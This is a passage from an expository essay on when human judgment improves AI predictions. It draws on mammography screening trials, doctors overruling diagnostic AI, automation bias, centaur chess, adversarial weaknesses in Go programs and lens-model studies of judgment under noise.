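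This is synergy for the hospital as a whole, though no doctor improves an AI prediction by adjusting it. The result is also a calculation from past readings. According to Eisemann and colleagues, an earlier retrospective study of mammograms by Leibig's team also found that letting software decide the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones to radiologists gave better results than either alone.

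A Spanish trial called AITIC tested a similar division during real screening. According to the French Institut national du cancer, two radiologists read the mammograms of 31,301 women in the usual way. In parallel, software cleared the low-risk mammograms without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The second method cut the radiologists' reading by 63.6 percent. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that it also found more cancers, 7.3 per 1,000 women compared with 6.3, but raised recalls from 4.8 to 5.5 percent.

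Because both methods covered the same women, the researchers could see what each one missed. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the two methods together found 252 cancers. The AI method alone found 54 of these and ordinary reading alone found 24. The software had cleared 11 of the 24 as low risk, so no radiologist in the AI method saw them. The other 13 went to radiologists, who missed them despite having AI support. Overall, the AI method found 30 more cancers than ordinary reading, with about 220 extra recalls. It found 35 percent more in situ cancers but only 10 percent more invasive ones. As in MASAI, it is therefore uncertain how much good the extra diagnoses did.

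In PRAIM, radiologists found few additional cancers by checking mammograms that software had tagged as normal. There were 154,891 such mammograms in the AI group. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women, and 20 had cancer. If nobody had read these mammograms, the AI group's cancer detection rate would have been 16.7 percent above the control group's instead of 17.6 percent, and its recall rate would have been 15 percent below. Reading them is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is at least 94 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, even before counting the radiologists' time. Some health services might well accept that ratio.

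Software can also replace one of two readers. Eisemann and colleagues cite a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist and an AI system found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4 percent fewer women. Hiding the AI opinion until the doctors have made a first decision prevents them from counting the AI evidence twice in that decision. In GEMINI, a British study described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result, and a third settled any disagreement. If they decided against a recall but the AI system had flagged the mammogram for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed it.

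Fixed rules for combining the opinions may also help in uncertain cases. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (2026) used past mammograms from 35,709 patients and found that merging the radiologist's and the AI system's decisions in uncertain cases raised the accuracy score from 0.83 to 0.88. But the unaided radiologists in that study caught only 54.8 percent of cancers, leaving plenty of room for improvement.

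It is less clear how well software would do if nobody checked it. *ESR Essentials* (2025), guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI systems clearly outscored radiologists in reading experiments, 0.87 to 0.81. When compared with radiologists' original decisions in ordinary screening, the AI systems were about equally accurate. Radiologists may read differently in an experiment, where no patient depends on the result. A study that uses only experimental readings could therefore make the software look like a better replacement for radiologists than it is.

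In the British study with 39 months of follow-up, Google's system caught 54.1 percent of the cancers, while the first radiologist in real screening caught 43.7 percent, though the system wrongly flagged slightly more healthy women. It also detected a quarter of the interval cancers. But when the team installed the system at 12 sites, they had to reset its threshold for flagging a case because the new mammograms differed from the earlier ones. Noticing a problem like this is the kind of supervision that Kahneman and Klein wanted people to keep doing.

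### When doctors overrule the AI system

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sets out conditions for synergy when the doctor keeps the final decision. If the doctor never goes against an answer that both the doctor and the AI system gave, synergy requires that the doctor be right more than half the time when overruling the AI system, and that the AI system be right more than half the time when the doctor gives way to it.

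If the AI system is more accurate than the doctor, only the condition for overruling it matters, because the condition for giving way to it follows. This is the rule derived earlier for yes-or-no decisions. If the doctor is more accurate, it is enough that giving way to the AI system usually helps. Doctors sometimes reject an answer that they and the AI system both gave initially, and Campagner and colleagues extend the condition to include the errors this corrects and causes.

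They checked the theory against seven sets of medical decisions. Six involved images or video, and the seventh used electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity). In all seven, the doctors gave an answer, saw the AI output, and then gave a final answer. The AI output was simulated in five of them. The last column of the table, based on counts that Campagner and colleagues report, shows how often doctors were right when they kept an answer that differed from the AI system's.

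| Task | AI output | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Doctors right when they overruled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries, MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Risk of bleeding, bowel video | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Small-bowel inflammation, video | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis, video | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
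| Colorectal growths, video | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal fractures, X-ray | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

Doctors did better with AI help in all seven, but synergy appeared in only three. In those three, the doctors alone were more accurate than the AI alone, which matches the pattern in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The spinal fracture result is the largest but also the least certain, because it comes from 288 decisions about just 12 X-rays. Some of the gains may also have come from looking at the same case a second time.

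Doctors in the four failures were at least as good at resisting wrong advice from the AI system as doctors in the three successes. When a doctor's first answer was right and the AI system's was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 85 to 91 percent of the time in the failures and 64 to 90 percent of the time in the successes. These counts come from Campagner and colleagues, who call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI system makes doctors less willing to correct it. That could happen, but their counts suggest a different explanation for these failures.

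They also kept their wrong answers 59 to 84 percent of the time when the AI system was right. The doctors reading spinal X-rays did so 19 percent of the time, and those reading videos of colorectal growths did so 23 percent of the time.

A stronger AI system also makes synergy harder even if it has no effect on how doctors behave. In the knee study, only the AI system was right in 284 decisions, and only the doctor was right in 223. Doctors who always kept their own answer would therefore have been right less often than the AI system alone. The small-bowel result is also hard to explain by dominance, because the AI system was only 3 points more accurate than the doctors. The doctors would have achieved synergy if slightly more of their overrides had been right.

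The problem could be more serious in ordinary practice. All the doctors in these studies had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI output. A radiologist who sees the output first may never form a separate opinion that could correct it.

### Following wrong advice and losing skill

The same counts show that *automation bias* led doctors to abandon a right answer between 9 and 36 percent of the time after they saw wrong AI output. The highest figure comes from the videos of colorectal growths, where doctors gave up 540 right answers. But they also corrected 827 of their own wrong answers by following the AI system, so the combination still did better than either the doctors or the system alone. Training doctors to be more sceptical of the system could lead them to abandon fewer right answers but also to correct fewer wrong ones.

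In PRAIM, which took place under real conditions, the software assessed every mammogram but showed its tags only in the AI-supported program. We can therefore compare how radiologists in the two groups dealt with mammograms the software classed as "normal".

| Mammograms that the software tagged as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
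| Biopsies per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among these mammograms, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. They also spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 for mammograms that had neither a tag nor a warning. This looks like automation bias, but they recalled slightly more of the women, so they weren't passing every mammogram as normal. The gap in cancers is on the edge of what chance could explain, and radiologists who chose their software case by case may have kept the more unusual-looking mammograms for the control group. Even if automation bias explains all 16 missing cancers, that is far fewer than the 204 diagnoses the safety net led to.

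Doctors may also come to trust a system more as they use it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists initially rejected 30 percent of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12 percent. Some still rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all.

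The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, which would be the best evidence in this field that feedback improves how doctors use a model. They may also have become less careful, particularly as the number of scans each read per month nearly doubled. Patients' death rates did not change, but they are too rough a measure to show which explanation is right. The hospital could test this by having an expert panel review a sample of the flagged scans from each year. If the radiologists had been learning, they would have accepted more of the real clots and kept rejecting the false alarms.

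Loss of skill is harder to detect than automation bias, because a doctor could follow good advice every day while slowly getting worse at reading without it. Neither rates of agreement with the software nor a trial that compares two groups of women can show this. The radiologists in Vietnam alternated between reading with and without AI help, and the predictions they had seen in earlier sessions did not affect their later unaided readings. But each radiologist made only 240 readings, far too few for a skill to fade.

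Dividing the cases could also change what doctors practise. If software clears most healthy mammograms, radiologists will see fewer examples of normal variation but spend more of their time on difficult images. We can't tell from the accuracy of the combined system whether this makes them better or worse. A screening programme could find out by hiding the AI output on a small random sample of mammograms each month and tracking how well each radiologist reads them. Radiologists could then compare their readings with the hidden output to see when it would have improved their decisions and when it would have misled them.

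## Players overruling engines in chess and Go

Every game of chess or Go ends with a clear result, whereas radiologists often can't check their answers. The rules never change and both players can see the whole board, so neither game has broken-leg cases, in which a person knows a relevant fact that the model lacks. A player who overrules an *engine*, a program that analyses positions and chooses moves, has to find an error in how it evaluated the information it had.

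### Fixed rules and endless practice

If both sides played perfectly, the position on the board would settle the result. Games are uncertain because no person or program can calculate far enough ahead to play perfectly. An engine's errors in judging a position therefore contain no pure noise, and someone who understood the position better could in principle correct all of them. People should do well at overruling engines if noise is what makes human changes harmful, but badly if people help mainly where a model has little data to learn from.

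People can become very skilled at chess and Go. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) recounts that chess experts rely on recognising familiar arrangements of pieces, not just on looking further ahead than weaker players. This recognition tells them which moves are worth analysing.

A program can get far more practice, though. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000 games. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so its developers could produce as many games as their computing time allowed, each with a known result.

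Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found that chess players improved as chess computers spread, because the computers replaced scarce human practice partners. But the computers didn't make typically human mistakes, so people who trained with them didn't learn to exploit such mistakes.

### Two amateurs with three computers

In 1998, a year after IBM's Deep Blue beat him, the world champion Garry Kasparov introduced *advanced chess*, in which each player could consult an engine during the game. He hoped the engine would check the tactics while the person supplied strategic judgement and longer-term plans. Later *freestyle* tournaments let teams use any number of people, programs and computers. Players call a person and an engine working together a *centaur*.

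Eight large freestyle events took place online between 2005 and 2008, when the best engines were already stronger than the best people. In 2005, according to Behavioral Scientist, the world's seventh-ranked player lost five games to a supercomputer and drew one. In the medical studies where synergy appeared, the doctors had been more accurate than the AI system. Synergy in freestyle chess would be more surprising, because the person was the weaker partner.

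Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three computers to win the first event, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). They beat teams that included strong grandmasters. Their ratings were 1685 and 1398. Without computers, a player rated 1685 would expect to score about 1 percent of the points against a grandmaster rated 2500.

ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two versions of the program Hydra, running on powerful machines with 16 and 32 processors, went out in the main section of the same event. One engine reached the quarter-finals without human help, but a grandmaster with a less powerful machine easily beat it, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

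Later events favoured the teams less clearly. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) describes the qualifying round of the sixth event, which had 112 entrants. About half let their engines play automatically, and these entrants took five of the ten places in the final. Having a person involved therefore didn't noticeably improve an entrant's chance of qualifying. One of the five human-engine teams that qualified had found time to play only two games with a person involved. An engine on 32 processors finished first, no grandmaster qualified, and the account that had won in 2005 came 54th.

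Even so, no engine playing alone won any of the first five finals. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) write in *Modeling the Centaur* that centaurs took first place throughout the series. Cramton also qualified for the eighth event's final, according to ChessBase, so his earlier success was probably not just luck.

These results are still weak evidence that people improved the engines' moves. Entrants used different computers, programs and libraries of prepared openings, and a qualifying round lasted only eight games. To isolate the effect of overrides, an organiser would have had to enter the same engine twice on identical hardware, once alone and once with a person who could overrule it.

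### Comparing the quality of moves

The games provide more evidence than the final standings. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) used a later engine to analyse 129 games from three freestyle finals in 2007 and 2008. They estimated the rating of a player who would make moves of that quality, and did the same for 84 games between leading engines of the time. They also analysed games from a 2013 engine tournament.

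| Games | Estimated rating, all moves | Estimated rating, up to move 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

A lead of 121 rating points over the engines of 2007–08 would correspond to a score of about 67 percent in a match. But the engines' games were much longer, and their late moves lowered their estimated rating. When the researchers excluded moves after move 60, the lead fell to 56 points, which corresponds to a score of about 58 percent. The smaller lead is roughly 2.6 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

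The comparison favours the freestyle finalists in other ways. The engines ran on ordinary personal computers, while freestyle entrants could use several programs and much faster machines. The sample includes the sixth final, for which five engine-only entrants had qualified, so some of the moves that the researchers credited to human-computer teams may have involved no person.

Regan's larger study, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (University at Buffalo), covers all eight events and gives a mixed result. He ranked 850 freestyle performances alongside 849 by engines alone. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for how often their moves matched those of the engine Stockfish, but they had no lead in average error, which measures how much worse their moves were than Stockfish's choices.

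The teams' style of play could explain part of this difference. Regan and colleagues found that the teams steered games into positions with fewer reasonable moves. Choosing the same move as Stockfish is easier when only one move avoids disaster. Unlike a simple count of matching moves, the ratings in the table allow for this.

In the Los Angeles Times interview *A top expert on chess cheating explains* (2022), Regan said he had corroborated that the teams made better moves than computers alone. His data support this for the finals, but less clearly for the events as a whole. Combining people and engines probably helped, but it is uncertain how much of the benefit came from people overruling an engine. By 2013, engines playing alone had nearly matched the estimated ratings of the freestyle finalists, and Regan and colleagues concluded that the teams' advantage had not lasted.

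Researchers have done little to update this evidence. Ciancarini and Pareschi examined 84 studies of chess and strategic reasoning published since 2023 and found that only seven evaluated whether people and AI systems complement each other.

### Choosing engines, time and lines to study

A person can help an engine win without choosing any moves. Sujay Jagannathan's 32-processor machine led the sixth qualifier, but he had come second last in the previous final with an engine on similarly powerful hardware. He told Nickel that he had since prepared the openings better and had fewer software faults, and that luck had also played a part.

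Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, studied 112 players who had entered centaur tournaments, in which people play with engines, and had also played ordinary chess. In ordinary games, a player whose rating was 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win, but in centaur games the player's own rating made almost no difference.

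Better engines didn't explain who won either, since everyone could get a strong one. But players who had done well in earlier tournaments with engines tended to keep doing well. Krakowski and colleagues attribute this to skill at selecting, tuning and managing engines, which was unrelated or even negatively related to skill at ordinary chess. Faster computers may explain some of these players' success. Because both sides had engines, the study can't show that a player and an engine together play better than the engine alone. A player may be better than other people at working with an engine and still make it play worse than it would alone.

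Players can also contribute by deciding how to divide the available time. A player with three computers could notice that the engines disagree about a position and analyse it for longer, without claiming to know the best move. This takes time, and many players told organisers that they wanted slower games because these might give people a better chance. In the second freestyle event, which used faster games, four of the eight finalists were engines playing alone.

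People also decide which positions to study before a tournament where engines are banned. According to a ChessBase column, top players often pass over an engine's first choice in favour of a playable move that their opponent may have overlooked. The engine can evaluate the move, but the player may know more about what the opponent has studied. That knowledge is private information, even though both players can see the whole board.

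### When the engine is much stronger

In 2014 Magnus Carlsen reached a rating of 2882, the highest any person had achieved. Behavioral Scientist put the best engines of its time at around 3300. With a rating gap of about 420, Carlsen would expect to score 8 percent of the available points against them. The human and engine rating scales are not perfectly comparable, but the gap has probably grown since, because engines have kept improving. By 2022, Regan was saying that ordinary software on a phone could beat anyone in the world.

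As the gap in strength between engine and player grows, the player has fewer engine errors to correct. Suppose an engine makes 400 moves over ten games and two of them are mistakes. A player who overrules it three times a game changes 30 moves. Even if the player corrects both mistakes, the other 28 changes replace moves that needed no correction. Some of these changes will do no harm, because a position can have several good moves, but none can be much better than the engine's move.

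Behavioral Scientist, drawing on the economist Tyler Cowen, says that the best freestyle chess players overruled their engines only a handful of times a game, while overconfident grandmasters interfered too often. This explanation fits the amateurs' win in 2005, but it rests mostly on anecdotes.

Shoresh and Loewenstein tested the effect of the gap by simulating teams. Each team paired Maia, which imitates people rated about 1900, with Leela, which learned only by playing itself. When the two chose different moves, a "manager" decided between them. The researchers measured each team's score against a third program, counting a draw as half a win.

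When the partners were about equally strong, Maia scored 40 percent alone and Leela 35 percent. The team scored 48 to 50 percent with a strong engine as manager, and 54 percent with a manager that had learned from the results of many games when to trust each partner. The learned manager saw the position but not the two suggested moves, so it couldn't compare them and pick the better one. The most powerful version of the strong engine would have scored 94 percent playing the games itself, but it was worse at managing the team than the learned manager.

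The researchers then paired Maia with progressively stronger versions of Leela. Both managers still achieved synergy after the first increase in strength, but neither did after the next two. Maia still suggested useful moves, but they had become rare and hard to identify. An "oracle" manager, which tested each suggestion by simulating the rest of the game against the actual opponent, improved considerably on Leela even in the most unequal teams, although it chose Maia's moves only occasionally.

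No real player could use such an oracle. Maia is also an imperfect stand-in for a person, because it suggests a move without looking ahead and can't explain its reasons. But the simulation supports the freestyle players' claim that knowing when to trust a partner is different from being good at chess.

### Fewer decisive games, less feedback

Strong engines also make the results less informative because more games end in draws. In the records that Krakowski and colleagues collected, which end in 2017, 39 percent of ordinary games were drawn, compared with 54 percent of centaur games and 77 percent of engine-only games. Centaurs made serious mistakes at about a sixth of the rate of players in ordinary games.

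Suppose one player wins 60 percent of the games that aren't drawn. The players would need about 194 decisive games to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing this from equal skill. That means about 320 games in total at the draw rate for ordinary chess, or about 840 at the rate for engines. A person could therefore get a clear result from every game and still take years to learn whether their choices were helping.

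This matters most in correspondence chess, where games can last for months. Regan notes that the main international federation doesn't forbid engine use. Some of the centaur games that Krakowski and colleagues studied came from a correspondence server, but the 54 percent figure also covers faster games. Engines have improved since 2017, so strong correspondence players probably draw even more often now. The remaining differences between them may be real but would take a very long time to measure.

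### Being told the move or only warned

Most people who use an engine's advice don't have it for every decision. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues studied the effects of such intermittent help on about 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held official chess titles. They played full games under three conditions. In some games, an AI tool showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only alerted them that the moment was critical. In the rest, they had no help.

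Showing players the best move improved their immediate move more than a warning did, but once the help stopped, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. After a warning, players also made better moves later. Overall, both kinds of help were better than none.

For experts, who often need only to know when to think harder, a warning provided more than 70 percent of the benefit of seeing the best move. Weaker players gained less, since they may think for longer and still not find the move.

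The researchers believe that seeing the answer interrupted players' thinking and made them put in less effort. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* quotes one participant: "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Another possible explanation is that the best move led to positions that the player didn't understand. An engine may choose a move because of a precise continuation that a person would miss. The strong engine that managed Maia and Leela had a similar problem, because it evaluated each move as though it would play the rest of the game itself.

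The researchers could separate these explanations by asking new players to take over just after the recommended move. If the new players also played badly, the position was probably too difficult. If they played well, it would be more likely that the original players had tried less hard after that move.

The experiment shows augmentation, but its design could not show synergy. An engine that played every move would presumably have beaten all the participants. The warnings also relied on an engine to identify the critical moments, whereas someone supervising an engine would have to recognise them unaided.

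### Rare mistakes in superhuman Go programs

An engine can be far stronger than any person on average and still make mistakes that an amateur would avoid. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied KataGo, the strongest Go program whose code is public. Earlier researchers had trained an opponent to find KataGo's weaknesses, and it won 97 percent of its games against a 2022 version by creating a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudged. People could easily understand the danger and explain to a novice how to avoid it.

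Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was training on examples of these positions, which KataGo's developer had done for newer versions. Those versions defended well against the original opponent, but Tseng's team trained a new opponent that beat a 2024 version in more than half of their games.

For the second defence, the researchers put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of training against opponents that kept adapting to it. It learned to beat nearly every opponent it had met, but a new opponent then won 81 percent of games at one setting, after training with less than 5 percent of the computing power used for the defended program. The defence did help somewhat, as KataGo was harder to beat when it looked further ahead. For the third defence, the researchers built a Go program with a different type of neural network, but it had the same weakness.

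The researchers suspect that self-play is part of the cause. A program that plays only against itself may never explore positions that both sides misjudge. It then gets an enormous amount of feedback, but almost none about those positions. More games of the same kind won't necessarily correct the mistake, so a person may be able to help.

It is less certain that a supervisor would catch the mistake during play, because strong programs often make moves that look strange but turn out to be good. Suppose a program makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 ordinary games of 100 moves each. A supervisor who spots 90 percent of these mistakes, but also objects to one sound move in 1,000, would make about 110 wrong overrides for every right one. The supervisor would do more good than harm only if a missed mistake did over 110 times as much harm as a wrong override.

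Against an opponent who provokes the mistake in half of the games, the same supervisor would make about 450 right overrides and 100 wrong ones. Knowing that someone is trying to exploit the program can therefore matter more than being good at Go. The supervisor would also have to act before the position was lost, and might hesitate after watching the program win hundreds of games.

Someone who knew about the weakness could watch only for that and leave every other move to the program. The new opponents mostly exploited variations of the original weakness. These differed enough to defeat a program trained on earlier ones, but Tseng and colleagues say people find them all about equally easy to handle. A supervisor who had learned to recognise one would therefore have a good chance of recognising the next. But one new opponent found a different kind of weakness, which a supervisor watching only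 for the first could miss.

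## Experiments that vary noise and feedback

Chess and share trading differ in noise, feedback, the amount of data and the strength of the models, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. In a laboratory, an experimenter can change one of these and hold the rest constant. Psychologists have done this for decades with simple prediction tasks, though mostly with people who had no model to help them.

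### Learning to predict from cues

In the standard task, a participant uses a few numbers, called cues, to predict another number. For example, they might use a student's scores on two tests to predict the student's final mark. After each prediction, the experimenter may reveal the right answer. The participant then moves on to the next student, often for about a hundred rounds.

The students are usually imaginary. The experimenter invents each final mark by multiplying the test scores by fixed weights, adding the results and then adding a random number. Larger random numbers make the task noisier without changing the rule the participant has to learn. If the sum of the weighted scores has a variance of 4 and the random numbers have a variance of 1, the signal-to-noise ratio is 4, and the best possible predictions have a correlation of 0.89 with the marks. If the random numbers instead have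 a variance of 12, the ratio is one third and the highest possible correlation is 0.5.

The *lens model*, which began with the psychologist Egon Brunswik, divides a person's accuracy into parts. A researcher fits one linear formula that predicts the outcomes from the cues, and another that predicts the person's judgements from the same cues. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects them:

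r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

- r_a is *achievement*, the correlation between the person's judgements and the outcomes.
- R_e is the predictability of the task, the correlation between the first formula's predictions and the outcomes.
- R_s is the person's consistency, the correlation between the second formula's predictions and the judgements the person actually made.
- G is *matching*, the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is 1 if the person gives the cues the right relative weights.
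- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. This term measures valid knowledge outside the linear model.

Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, illustrate the terms with a study that compared physicians' judgements of the severity of Hodgkin's disease, made from biopsy slides, with how many months each patient lived. If a physician noticed something important that the researchers had not recorded as a cue, the physician's judgements would differ from the second formula's predictions in the same cases where survival differed from the first's, and C would be positive. But C would also be positive if the physician used the recorded cues in a valid way that a straight-line formula couldn't represent. A better model could copy that, so a positive C doesn't prove that the physician has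 private information.

For example, suppose a person has G of 0.9, R_s of 0.8 and C of 0.1, in a task with R_e of 0.8. The first part of the equation comes to 0.58 and the second to 0.04, so the person's achievement is 0.61, compared with 0.8 for the formula fitted to the outcomes. Perfect matching and consistency would only raise the person's achievement to 0.8. To do better than the formula, the person would need knowledge of the kind that C measures.

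C corresponds to the correlation between information and residual in the worked example on adjustments. Adding the part of the person's judgements that the cues don't explain can reduce the formula's squared error by at most a fraction C².

### Similar skill in noisy and predictable tasks

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model results from 78 papers that appeared between 1954 and 2006 and covered 259 task environments. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249.) An environment had 19 participants on average, who each made about 88 judgements.

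Average achievement was 0.55. Matching averaged 0.81 and consistency 0.80, so people were fairly good at weighting the cues and fairly steady in applying their weights. C averaged only 0.05. At that value, using what people knew beyond the cues would remove a quarter of one percent of a formula's squared error. The average is low partly because many experimenters invented outcomes about which the cues held all there was to know, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered C as zero when such a study didn't report it.

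Experts had a higher C than novices, 0.17 compared with 0.03. By the same reasoning, their extra knowledge could remove about 3 percent of a formula's squared error, a small amount estimated from only 27 environments. Experts matched the cue weights less well than novices did, but they also faced noisier tasks, and the difference disappeared once Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for noise and C.

Surprisingly, the predictability of the task had almost no correlation with matching (−0.01) or consistency (0.08) across all the environments. People did about as well at finding the right weights and sticking to them in noisy tasks as in predictable ones. Their predictions were still less accurate in noisy tasks, because the task's predictability, R_e, limits achievement whatever the person does.

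This is evidence against the idea that noise by itself stops people from learning a rule. But few of the tasks were as noisy as tasks in finance. The average R_e was 0.79, or a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.7, whereas the best models of monthly stock market returns correlate about 0.13 with the outcome. A participant would need more than 400 rounds to have a good chance of detecting a relationship that weak, but the learning experiments averaged 103 rounds.

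### Models that replace the people they imitate

The lens model also lets researchers measure how much accuracy people lose through inconsistency. They can replace a person with the formula that predicts that person's judgements, a method known as *bootstrapping*. The formula uses the person's weights, right or wrong, but applies them the same way every time. Its correlation with the outcome is G × R_e.

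In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He built a linear model of each clinician's judgements. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, even though he had fitted them only to the clinicians' judgements, without using the patients' true diagnoses.

In the numerical example above, the person's achievement is 0.61 and the model of that person would achieve 0.72. To match the model, the person would need a C of 0.4, far above the average. In a noisier task, with R_e of 0.3 and the other values unchanged, a C of about 0.09 would be enough. The model gains less from consistency when its rule predicts the outcome poorly. Karelaia and Hogarth's data fit this, since bootstrapping had a larger advantage in more predictable environments. However, C also tends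 to fall as noise increases, because pure noise makes up more of what the first formula leaves unexplained.

Models of the judges had a modest advantage on average, correlating 0.64 with the outcomes compared with 0.55 for the judges themselves. For experts the gap was only about 0.01, because their extra knowledge nearly made up for their inconsistency. Similarly, only the better bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city beat models of their own decisions. Kaufmann and colleagues found a greater benefit from bootstrapping after correcting for measurement error and other faults in the original studies.

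Bootstrapping needs only a record of past judgements, so it is most useful where an organisation has no outcomes to fit a model to, or has only one-sided feedback. It doesn't show whether a person should adjust a model fitted to outcomes. Such a model already has the consistency that gave Goldberg's models their advantage, and it usually has better weights too.

### Why people become less consistent

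The psychologist Berndt Brehmer reported in 1976 that people were less consistent in less predictable tasks. He thought that people look for a rule that is always right and, because a noisy task has no such rule, abandon good rules after a few misses and try others. Nigel Harvey later proposed that people also imitate noise. Someone who has watched sales jump up and down may make forecasts that do the same, although the best forecasts would be much smoother.

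Either habit would make noise lower achievement twice, once by making the task less predictable and again by making the person less consistent. A person who weights the cues perfectly, has no other knowledge, and is exactly as consistent as the task is predictable would achieve 0.81 in a task with R_e of 0.9. With R_e of 0.5, achievement would fall to 0.25, half of what a perfectly consistent person would achieve.

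The two explanations imply different remedies. People who keep switching rules might stop once they learn the true weights or hear that no rule is perfect. Those who imitate noise might already know the rule and need to understand that a forecast should leave out the random part.

Brehmer's claim seems to contradict the finding that people performed about equally well in noisy and predictable tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth partly resolve this by separating laboratory and field studies. Brehmer believed, from a small sample, that the pattern held in both. In Karelaia and Hogarth's larger sample, predictability and consistency had a correlation of 0.52 across 45 field environments but were not significantly related in the laboratory. About four fifths of the environments came from laboratories, so the overall correlation was close to zero. In the field studies, matching did not change significantly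 with noise, so people seem to have kept roughly the right weights but applied them less consistently in noisier environments.

The field result may be partly an illusion, though, because a formula with many cues can fit a small number of cases well by chance. With ten cues and 30 cases, it will typically have a correlation of about 0.6 with random numbers. In a field study, the researcher fits both formulas to the same cases, so having many cues and few cases exaggerates both R_e and R_s. Comparing studies with different numbers of cues and cases could therefore make consistency appear to rise with predictability even if it did not. All the field studies used more than three cues, and a quarter of all the environments had 25 judgements per person or fewer.

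The laboratory result mostly comes from comparing separate experiments, which differed in their cues, instructions and participants as well as in noise, and these differences could hide a real effect. R_s is also an imperfect measure of consistency, because someone who consistently applies a curved rule will get a low score. Showing people the same case twice would measure consistency more directly. On this evidence, noise clearly reduces accuracy and may make experienced people less consistent, but it doesn't appear to stop them from finding roughly the right weights.

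### Outcomes teach less than information about the task

Many of the experiments also varied what participants learned between rounds. With *outcome feedback*, they learn the right answer to each case. With *cognitive feedback*, they learn about their own judgements, such as how heavily they have been weighting each cue. With *task information*, they learn how the cues relate to the outcome, for example by seeing the true weights.

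The table shows how much people improved from their first block of rounds to their last. Performance here is matching multiplied by consistency, which leaves out the effect of noise on accuracy. Some experiments gave more than one kind of feedback.

| Feedback | Environments | Performance at the start | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Outcomes | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Cognitive feedback | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
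| Task information | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

People who started badly had more room to improve, so the raw figures overstate the benefit of task information. After allowing for this and for other differences between the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth estimated that task information added roughly 0.1 to the improvement. They found no benefit from outcomes or cognitive feedback. However, they found no significant effect of task information when they analysed achievement, so its advantage is less certain than it appears in the table.

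The improvement among people with no feedback is odd, and ten environments are too few to explain it. Practice may have made people more consistent. The table does not show that outcome feedback makes judgement worse, because the experimenters did not randomly assign the kinds of feedback across the whole collection.

Earlier research suggests that the value of outcomes depends on noise. Karelaia and Hogarth cite studies in which outcomes helped people with simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but not with complex, uncertain ones. A 1973 experiment by Hammond, Summers and Deane found that outcomes could hinder learning under uncertainty. A participant who applies the right weights and then sees a result 20 points from their prediction has a reason to change those weights. Showing participants the true weights avoids this problem because the weights contain no noise.

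This helps explain why the sales planners learned so little from thousands of results. It also supports showing them the average effect of similar promotions instead of leaving them to remember individual ones. But a company that knows the average effect can program it into the forecasting software. Task information makes people judge more like the formula, and even with perfect matching and consistency they would only equal it.

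### Noise makes people reject good models

Noise can affect whether people use a model at all. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti, in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, found that people were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict. They attribute this to *diminishing sensitivity to error*, meaning that people care more about the difference between errors of 0 and 5 than about the difference between errors of 30 and 35.

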